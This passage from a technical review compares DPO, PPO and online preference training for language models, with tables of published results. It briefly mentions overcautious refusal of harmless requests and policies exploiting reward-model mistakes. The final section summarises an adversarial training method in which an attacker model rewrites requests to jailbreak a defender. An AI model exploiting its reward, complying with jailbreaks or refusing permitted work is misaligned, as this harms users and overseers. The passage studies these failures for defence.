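The original dataset counts as close to the fine-tuned model because that model had learned to imitate both responses in every pair. Pairs from the two better sources contain at least one response that the starting model might plausibly write. The pairs from 800 and 4,000 updates show that a large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. These results support the original DPO paper's advice to take pairs from the reference model. Doing so resembles the first stage of online training, when the policy is still close to the starting model.

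The team used open datasets and fairly small models, and they caution that state-of-the-art models might behave differently. They did not try to equalise computation, so the results do not show which method is better for a given amount of it. They also reject the conclusion that offline methods are bound to underperform. An offline algorithm is effectively online if someone keeps updating its data, and more careful data generation could avoid some of the problems they found.

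### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods developers were choosing between. It proves that any policy PPO could reach by maximising a perfectly fitted reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO could not reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

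Their safety experiments show how much DPO depends on its starting model and data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and scored the results with separate models.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from general fine-tuning | | |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| After more fine-tuning on safe responses | | |
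| DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, four rounds of new responses | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |

PPO produced safe responses from either starting model. DPO became safer when the starting model was closer to the data. Further rounds of training on new responses, labelled by a reward model, made DPO as safe as PPO but did not improve its helpfulness. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both safety and helpfulness without any new samples, so some of the problem came from the content of the pairs rather than their age.

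On Anthropic's dialogue data, the difference was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over DPO with new responses was 36% to 28%.

The largest differences were in competitive programming, where the team trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

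| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on recorded programs | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0 |
| DPO on new programs | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass of DPO on recorded programs, the model mostly wrote meaningless code. This looks more like a collapsed run than a fair measure of offline training. Unlike in the DeepMind experiment, test cases check every new program, so PPO gets information that the original data did not contain. DPO on new programs had the same tests and still made the model worse, so fresh samples and accurate labels were not enough to make DPO work here. Some of the pairs in that DPO run were still partly off-policy, because the team used a recorded solution as the preferred response when the model failed to write any correct program for a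 problem.

PPO's success depended on careful tuning. With a basic implementation, the score on introductory APPS problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the reward signal within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Some earlier results in DPO's favour may therefore reflect weak versions of PPO. But even after tuning, PPO did not always help. A Code Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 29.4% on the introductory problems with PPO, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 30.0%.

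Later comparisons have supported PPO's advantage, but with smaller margins and some exceptions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same data for both methods, limited to about 61,000 pairs. PPO did better on every dataset. On average, it led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On a dataset from StackExchange, PPO improved on the fine-tuned model and DPO did not.

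*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found the opposite order, with DPO beating PPO in 62% of comparisons. But DPO won only 26% of comparisons against the paper's own reinforcement-learning method, which is designed to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. An online method can therefore lose to DPO if it exploits its reward model's mistakes, and limiting this problem may change the ranking.

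### When the best responses are unusual

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh responses matter. They built tasks in which they could control which responses were best. In one task, shorter responses were always better, but the reference model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, responses closest to the dataset's average length were best, and the reference model already wrote these often.

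One experiment used PPO and varied how stale the training data became. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time, then trained on them in groups of 64. With 64 responses, every update used responses from the current policy. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy three updates old.

Fresher data led to faster learning and better results when short responses were best, but made almost no difference when average-length responses were best. Freshness mattered even more when the team also cut short 95% of the responses in the preference data, which made them unlike the reference model's writing. These comparisons involve delays of only a few updates, so they don't directly measure what is lost by training on a fixed dataset.

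In one comparison of offline and on-policy DPO, a reward model labelled the new pairs for the on-policy version. On the tasks that favoured short responses, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and finished with better results. It also beat PPO, so the gain did not depend on reinforcement learning. On the task that favoured average lengths, all the methods did about equally well.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that real preference data usually resembles the harder case, because people tend to favour longer responses than models normally write. Consistent with this, fresher data improved two other online algorithms used to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The same reasoning might explain why Chatbot Arena was the exception in the DeepMind experiments. A fixed dataset would be less of a disadvantage there if the starting model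 was already likely to produce good responses. The DeepMind team acknowledges this kind of case but did not investigate it.

PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch of responses as with one, probably because it ignores responses whose probabilities have changed too much. A supervised method that imitates the best of several samples lacks this safeguard. It benefited from a second update on each sample, but too much reuse limited its performance.

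The study also separates the effect of using fresh responses from that of lowering the probability of dispreferred ones. Among purely offline methods, DPO outperformed fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone on both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Again, the difference was large when good responses were unusual and small otherwise. Combining fresh responses with a contrastive loss worked better than using either alone.

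### Later evidence on fresh responses

Newer experiments have also found an advantage in training on fresh responses. Zhang found that repeated rounds of DPO consistently outperformed offline DPO. The explicit preference model that labelled the new responses also classified them more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, as the DeepMind proxies had. Kim and colleagues found that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved with each round, whereas some existing methods got worse with more rounds.

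Online training can also prevent failures that offline pairs do not address. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to turn requests about sound into equaliser settings, which had to follow a strict format. Models trained using DPO with a low β often broke the format on unfamiliar requests. Online training with GRPO immediately penalised every badly formatted response, which kept the policy to the format. The task is narrow, and a program could check the format reliably. Such a check gives online training information that the preference pairs may not contain, as the test cases did in programming.

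Two 2025 papers suggest that more on-policy data is not always better. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), relying on it too heavily can make training unstable and seriously reduce performance. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) found that a model benefits from different kinds of responses at different stages of training, so a single source may not suit every stage.

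Theoretical work by Kim and colleagues also gives some support to the DeepMind team's view that better data generation could help offline methods. They designed a method for choosing responses that developers can work out before training begins. Under the assumptions of their analysis, combining this method with on-policy samples guarantees convergence in two rounds, however poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one.

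## Why fresh samples help when the labels stay the same

In the DeepMind experiments, online training beat offline training even though both used the same labels. A short argument suggests this should not happen.

1. The reward model in RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as DPO.
2. Sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer.
3. Both methods pursue the same objective.

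Training a reward model and sampling new responses helps in most comparisons, although it should gain nothing if all three premises hold. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this argument and then look for where it fails.

The first premise is often false in practice. The best public reward models are trained on a wider range of data than developers normally use for DPO, and in programming, test cases can check every new answer. Zhang notes that online training should be expected to have an advantage when the reward model was trained on extra data. The puzzle arises only in comparisons where the premise is true.

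The second premise follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A reward model is a function of the labels it learned from, so its scores for new responses cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those labels did. But the theorem limits only what an ideal learner could extract. A real learner may still find the scores useful, just as filling in a few digits of a Sudoku makes it easier even though the printed digits already determine the solution. The argument must therefore also assume that DPO and reward modelling learn equally well from the same pairs.

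### When the two routes must agree

The third premise is the equivalence behind DPO, which holds only under certain conditions. Swamy and colleagues first prove it without a reference model, assuming that every available reward model has the form log π(y|x) for some available policy π. RLHF fits one of these reward models to the pairs, then searches for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), so it is the same π. If the fitted rewards for three responses are log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2, reinforcement learning returns a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is the same policy that direct training on the pairs would have found.

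They prove a similar result with a reference model, provided the network can represent the best policy. Neither result depends on the number of pairs or how well they cover the possible responses. Both assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions.

That last condition may not hold, even though a reward model is usually the same network with a different final layer. Zhang trained an implicit and an explicit reward model on randomly flipped labels, with the same underlying network and optimiser settings. The implicit reward memorised the labels completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. The explicit model's final layer has one weight for each dimension of the hidden representation, whereas a policy's final layer has that many for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the policy far more ways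 to fit noise.

### The gap in a controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues compared two methods of training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both used the DPO loss, so a difference in optimisers could not affect the result. In the offline method, the policy trained on the recorded human comparisons. In the other, a reward model first trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both methods used the same number of updates.

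They call the second route online DPO, although the policy generates its responses in a batch before each round rather than at every update. One round of online DPO from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points of win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when both routes used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round starting from the offline DPO model also improved that model, and did better than a second pass over the recorded pairs.

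### Explanations for part of the gap

In their work on coverage, Song and colleagues, including Swamy, reject the third premise because DPO does not control the KL divergence on the responses its policy writes. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything, because HyPO, which adds the missing penalty, still fell short of fully online methods, and both routes in their own experiment had the same form of regularisation.

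The third premise can also fail when the policy network cannot represent the optimum, as in the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable variables to the DPO loss and needs no fresh samples. It consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did, so an offline method can fix at least some of this problem.

Fresh samples may not fix the problem. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy is too limited, online DPO can remain worse than RLHF, even with a carefully designed way of choosing responses. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF beat DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO won when they weakened the reward model instead. They also prove that online DPO can beat both RLHF and standard DPO if the policy and the reward model are equally limited. But their version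 of online DPO receives true preferences for each new pair, which add new information, so the second premise fails in this case.

Limited capacity does not easily explain the summarisation result, because both routes trained the same network with the DPO loss. The new pairs might still have led to a better compromise among the preferences that the network could not fit.

Another possibility is that the extra samples make the optimum easier to find, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier to solve. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added posts from the fine-tuning dataset, with pairs labelled by the reward model. This nearly tripled the number of pairs but barely changed the win rate. But the test covers only one kind of redundant data, and more posts might not have the same effect as more responses to the same post, or responses from a later policy.

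They also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. The fine-tuned model wrote every summary in the dataset, and GPT-4o labelled the pairs. Sampling from the fine-tuned model again, with the reward model as judge, now did no better than offline DPO, but a further round of sampling from the offline DPO model still helped. So new samples helped when they differed from the responses already in the dataset. The first result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which training through a reward model is an advantage in itself.

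### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a theory of that kind, in which a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it and therefore takes fewer examples to learn. For example, judging a route through a maze requires knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

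A policy that writes one token at a time is in the second position. Suppose one opening word can lead to two summaries, with rewards of 2 and 0, and another leads to a single summary with a reward of 1. A reward model has to learn these three scores. If β = 1 and the reference model gives the three summaries equal probability, the ideal policy must choose the opening word that leads to two summaries with probability (e² + e⁰)/(e² + e⁰ + e¹), or about 76%. That probability depends on the rewards of all the summaries that could follow. In a long response, the ideal probability of each token depends in the same way on an enormous number of possible endings.

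On this account, all three premises can be true, but the assumption that both methods learn equally well is false. Training a reward model tends to find a simple function that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for such functions, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that an offline method restricted to the same policies would find the same answer, under assumptions about what the networks can represent. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction without first training a reward model.

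Their evidence comes from changing how hard it is to write summaries and to judge them. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy. When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing was hardly more complex than judging, the extra round gained only about 1 point. Another test used word overlap with a human-written summary as the reward. A model that could judge this well would have to know the human summary, and could then easily write a good answer. The extra round gained nothing in this test, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

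The results of these tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples have less to add. In the overlap test, a reward model could hardly reconstruct the human summary from a few comparisons, and online training with a poor reward model would be useless on almost any theory. The account also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough labels. The gap stays constant at smaller dataset sizes, which is compatible with this prediction but does not confirm it.

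It is also unclear how often judging is easier. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2 found no such advantage on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. If that is typical of factual tasks, fresh samples should help little with them. In mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Training a judge of the policy's own size worked no better than prompting one. A small judge may therefore be enough for summaries but not for harder problems.

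Online training can help even when the task is judging. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and measured how well they picked the best of several programs. The online method GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 7 at 14 billion. The simple form of the theory does not predict this, but these models probably have to write out useful reasoning before giving a verdict, which is also a writing task.

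### How implicit and separate rewards generalise

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones, and were better at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a policy having to learn something harder than a reward model does. Razin and colleagues dispute this explanation. Their implicit reward models could recognise solutions to a graph problem without being able to write any.

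They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer less than once in 100 million attempts. An implicit reward model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing cannot explain why it judges worse.

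Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why DPO-trained policies write worse than RLHF-trained ones. Their theorem suggests how, since fitting the preference pairs can leave a policy much better at judging responses than at writing them. Sampling and scoring new responses is one way to use that judgment to improve its writing.

A theorem also supports their own explanation, that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, training never changes the difference between the implicit rewards of two tokens that were not in the data. Accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50%, whereas an explicit reward model can do better.

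The next table shows the accuracy of both kinds on several tests, averaged over six language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
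| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When a policy in online training writes new responses to familiar prompts, many of the responses will express similar content in different words. Explicit models have an advantage on such responses, but it could disappear or even reverse if the training moved to new subjects.

Earlier results partly conflict with this. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, by an average of 3 points. It also did better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. That change is much smaller than the one from chat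 to mathematics, which may be why the results differ.

Lin and colleagues also measured how the choice of judge affects the policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds on its own responses to new prompts. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval was 10.1 after offline DPO. The score rose to 11.1 when they labelled the new responses with the implicit reward, and to 13.9 when they used a separate reward model. Fresh responses therefore helped a little with the weaker judge, but nearly three-quarters of the 3.8-point gain depended on the better one.

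Zhang instead kept the better judge and removed the fresh responses. In this method, DP3O, an explicit model learns from the recorded pairs and then estimates how likely people are to prefer each recorded winner. DPO trains on these probabilities, usually blended with the original labels. If the explicit model gives a winner a 70% chance and the original label has no weight, then with β = 0.1 the loss is lowest at h = 8.5. With the original label alone, the loss would keep falling as h increased, so there would be no finite target.

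A larger reward model supplied the true preferences in this experiment and judged the results. The table shows win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Training | Fresh responses | Win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | No | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| DPO, three rounds | Yes | 72.7% | 2.67 |

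DP3O recovered about half the gap without any new responses. Zhang calls its performance comparable to that of three-round DPO, but the remaining difference of nearly 5 points suggests that fresh responses matter as well. Replacing the explicit model with an implicit one made DP3O worse, so softer labels were not the only cause of the improvement. The set-up somewhat favoured explicit models, because the simulated preferences and the explicit model both followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

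### Limits that come from the labels

Even if the reward model is a better judge, it still learns from the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Zhang repeated the experiment after flipping some of the labels at random. With 30% flipped, three-round DPO scored 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and three-round DPO to 11.3%, with each round scoring lower than the one before. The reward model had become unreliable, and every round trained the policy on more of its mistakes.

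Correcting random errors like these does not require perfect new labels, because additional labels with the same error rate would gradually reveal the majority view. DP3O did best at both noise levels because its probabilities express some of the uncertainty. Consistent errors are harder to correct. If annotators always mistake a confident tone for accuracy, more labels from them will repeat the mistake, so correcting it requires labels from people who check the facts, or some other source of truth.

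Missing prompts affect both routes too. The last row of the accuracy table shows that reward models trained only on mathematics, whether implicit or explicit, were close to guessing on chat and code. A developer could collect thousands of chat prompts and sample any number of answers, but these models would label them almost at random. Only new labels, or a judge trained on other data, can help on subjects this far from the original. For nearby subjects, the old labels may still be useful, as they were when Lin and colleagues moved from Reddit posts to news.

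Conflicting raters create a different problem, because pooling judgements from people with diverse views often produces cycles, which Swamy and colleagues point out the Bradley–Terry model rules out. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More labels from the same people would only confirm the cycle. A model that compares two responses directly, without scoring each one, can represent the cycle using the existing labels, and Swamy and colleagues recommend research into such models. To give each person the answer they prefer, a developer would also need to know who made each judgement, which an ordinary preference pair does not record.

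Labels can also go out of date. Suppose annotators preferred an answer that correctly named a country's president at the time. After an election changes the president, a policy trained with DPO on those pairs and a reward model trained on them would both still favour the old name. The pairs don't show that the facts have changed, so fresh samples cannot correct the error without new labels or an up-to-date source.

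Unseen responses are a particular problem for offline training. In Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset, the fine-tuned model wrote every summary, so offline DPO had no examples of what the improved policy would write. A reward model trained on the same pairs could score the improved policy's summaries, and the policy got better without any new human or GPT-4o labels. Fresh samples can therefore solve this problem if the reward model scores them correctly.

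That condition is hard to meet. On *RMGAP*, even the strongest reward model picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that training judges on the policy's own responses led to better policies than training them on responses from elsewhere.

Collecting new preference labels on the policy's responses removes the need to rely on the old judge. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) study policies that must also keep an undesirable property, such as harmfulness, below a limit in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. They prove that if training seeks out new responses and collects preferences on them, its guarantees no longer depend on how well the original dataset covered the possible responses.

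## Refreshing the responses during training

Developers can collect preferences on a policy's new responses at every update, after a set number of updates, or only between a few long rounds of training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw a clear change in a model's behaviour after about 2,000 updates. At 128 pairs per update, that required 256,000 judgements. Human annotators would struggle to supply that many during training, so the labels usually come from a reward model, a prompted language model or a program that checks answers.

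Iterative DPO is the slowest version. It repeats the batch procedure that Swamy and colleagues used, in which a reward model picks each new pair from the policy's latest responses.

Zhang ran three rounds of iterative DPO, which beat offline DPO only after the third. Its win rate was 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Each round used a different third of the prompts, which partly explains the slow start. When Zhang flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO again needed all three rounds to overtake offline DPO.

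### Labels from a language model

Guo and colleagues refresh the responses at every update, without a reward model. The policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, generates two responses to a prompt, and a much larger version, PaLM 2-L, judges which is better. Models can favour whichever response comes first, so PaLM 2-L judges each pair in both orders and the method averages the results. It then updates the policy with one step on the DPO, IPO or normalised SLiC loss.

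They compared this with offline training on recorded human preferences. Human raters judged the resulting summaries of Reddit posts.

| Loss | Online version better | Tie | Offline version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC (normalised) | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. But the raters saw the best checkpoint from each run, so training the offline model for too long does not alone explain the gap they found.

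The two versions differed in their labels as well as their responses, and the labels mattered a great deal. The next table shows how online DPO did with judges of different sizes, as evaluated by another model, Gemini Pro.

| Model that labels the pairs | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
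| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, training on fresh responses improved the starting model but lost to offline training on human labels, although human raters scored the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Much of the online advantage on this task therefore came from PaLM 2-L's judgement. On a dialogue task with a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, online DPO beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons even with the weakest judge.

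A prompted judge is also easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues told it to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26, which was still above the starting model's rating. With a fixed dataset, the same change would have required new labels for the recorded pairs.

### Online IPO and the Nash equilibrium

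*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) proves that the RLHF optimum is also a stationary point of online DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Fresh responses do change IPO's target, because IPO rewards a response for beating those sampled from μ. In online IPO, those responses come from the policy being trained, so they change as the policy improves.

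In the earlier example, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. Suppose μ writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, offline IPO's best policy writes A 73% of the time and B 27%, because both beat C, which makes up most of the dataset. In online IPO, C becomes rare as the policy improves, so B is compared mainly with A, and the policy settles at about 99% A.

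At the resting point, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(P(y preferred to π)/τ)

where P(y preferred to π) is the chance that y beats a response from π. The policy appears on both sides. Given that its opponent plays π, the best reply is π again.

This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this game, each of two players chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the chance that its response wins, minus τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference model, plus τ times the same divergence for the opponent's policy. Calandriello and colleagues also show that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as an update from self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself.

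An equilibrium is most useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and 80% of the dataset's responses are A. Offline IPO with τ = 0.1 puts 97% of the probability on C, which beats A but always loses to B. The online equilibrium with a uniform reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and no opponent can beat that policy more than half the time.

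These proofs identify the resting point and the average direction of the updates, but they do not guarantee that a language model reaches that point. The team tested online IPO on one task, summarising news articles, using a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, and after the team had tuned all three methods, online IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons against online DPO and 61% against online SLiC.

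IPO-MD is a variant of online IPO that samples responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Online IPO beat it in only 51.5% of comparisons, which is within the variation between runs, so the samples did not have to come purely from the current policy.

### How often to refresh

Lanchantin and colleagues tried to vary only how often the copy of the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on ordinary chat requests. The labels came from an answer key for mathematics and from an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for chat.

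| Responses refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
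| Every update (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns give the percentage of problems solved. AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted win rate with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, and ArenaHard uses GPT-4o. (The paper seems to have swapped the headings of two further chat columns, since a later table lists the same scores under different ones.)

Every schedule that refreshed the responses beat offline DPO, even though the offline run's data were on-policy at the first update. Its responses came from the starting model, and the same judge labelled them as in the refreshed runs. This makes the comparison a stronger test of refreshing than one against old public data, where the responses may have come from a quite different model.

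The chat experiment isolates the effect of refreshing the responses better than the mathematics experiment does. In the mathematics experiment, the refreshed DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it frozen, so refreshing may not explain the whole gap of about 5 points on Math500. In the chat experiment, the reference model stayed frozen in every run, and the gap on AlpacaEval was still about 30 points.

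Refreshing the responses at every update instead of occasionally made little difference in mathematics. The three Math500 scores are within 2 points of each other, with standard errors of a little over 1. These errors cover variation between sampled answers, but not between training runs. On the chat benchmarks, refreshing every 10 updates did nearly as well as refreshing at every update on AlpacaEval, but scored 7 points lower on ArenaHard, well outside the margins of error.

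The team could wait 100 updates before refreshing the responses in mathematics, but found that schedule too unstable in chat. One likely reason is the number of prompts. The chat runs used only 1,000, in batches of 32, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the same responses. In mathematics, 100 updates covered 6,400 problems out of more than 250,000, and problems rarely repeated. The number of passes over the same responses may be a better guide to when to refresh them than the number of updates.

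Unlike in offline training, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses did not fall much during online and semi-online training on mathematics. Adding a supervised term to keep them up did not help, and neither did training on every combination of correct and incorrect answers instead of one random pair per problem.

These experiments do not show why fresh samples help when the labels stay the same, because the answer key and Athene-RM-8B supplied new information throughout training. A developer who has only a set of recorded human judgements would have to train a judge on them and might gain less.

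### Why coverage can improve from round to round

To explain why a second batch of fresh responses helps more than a larger first batch, Kim and colleagues propose that each round improves the coverage of the next. The first update moves the policy slightly closer to the ideal policy. The updated policy then generates more of the responses that distinguish good policies from nearly good ones, which makes the next labels more informative and the next update more accurate.

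Their theorem bounds the distance r between the parameters of the current policy and those of the ideal one. Leaving out logarithms and collecting the other constants into a, one round of on-policy DPO with n labelled pairs gives

(new r)² = a × C(r)/n

The coverage constant C(r) is large when a policy at distance r may cover the ideal policy badly, and it can be as large as e^(2r). Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), r starts at 3, and a/n = 0.01.

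| Round | r before the round | C(r) | r after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four batches had come from the starting policy, C would have stayed at 403 and the bound would be 1.0, about eight times as large as with refreshing. With batches a third of the size, the first round would give a bound of 3.5, which is worse than the starting point. Even with refreshing, the guarantee requires a first batch large enough to make up for the starting model's poor coverage.

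In general, reaching an error of ε takes a number of offline labels proportional to C/ε² in the worst case, where C is the starting constant. With on-policy DPO, C adds to the number of labels only through a number of rounds that grows with log(1/ε), and the remaining term, in 1/ε², does not contain C. The analysis also suggests using larger batches at the beginning, when coverage is bad, and at the end, when precision matters. This is because the number of labels needed to shrink r by a given proportion grows with C(r)/r², which in this example is 45 at r = 3, 7 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1.

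The theory assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy has a simple form with fixed features, and that each round minimises the DPO loss exactly. It also assumes that the labels reflect the true preferences. If a model supplies the labels, the policy converges on that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation, though they do not measure coverage. On Reddit summaries, the researchers trained one Pythia model for five rounds with fresh responses and another for five passes over the first round's responses. The second model stopped improving after one pass and then got worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, three passes of off-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 41.3. On-policy DPO reached 39.8 after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three.

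As in Zhang's experiment, the first round was worse than offline training, and the benefit came later. The final gain over offline DPO was 4 points, far less than in the Meta study. That study refreshed the responses much more often, but it also used a different reward model and far fewer prompts, so the two results do not show how much the extra refreshing contributed.

### When the prompts go stale too

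So far only the responses have changed, while the prompts came from a fixed list. In safety training, the prompts also go out of date, because people who want harmful answers look for requests that the model has not learned to refuse, and an older dataset does not contain these new attacks.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) generates new attacks during training. An attacker language model rewrites a request in two ways, and a defender model writes two answers to each version. A judge model compares the answers, and the attacker and defender, which have separate weights, both train on the resulting preferences.

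The attacker does better when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, as an overcautious model might when asked how to kill a Linux process. The team chose these goals because an attacker that only opposed the defender could win by making it write gibberish. The judge also checks that each rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of recorded prompts, so lower is better. Each of the last three rows shows the DPO-based version of the method with one part changed.

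| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Only the latest weights write the text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

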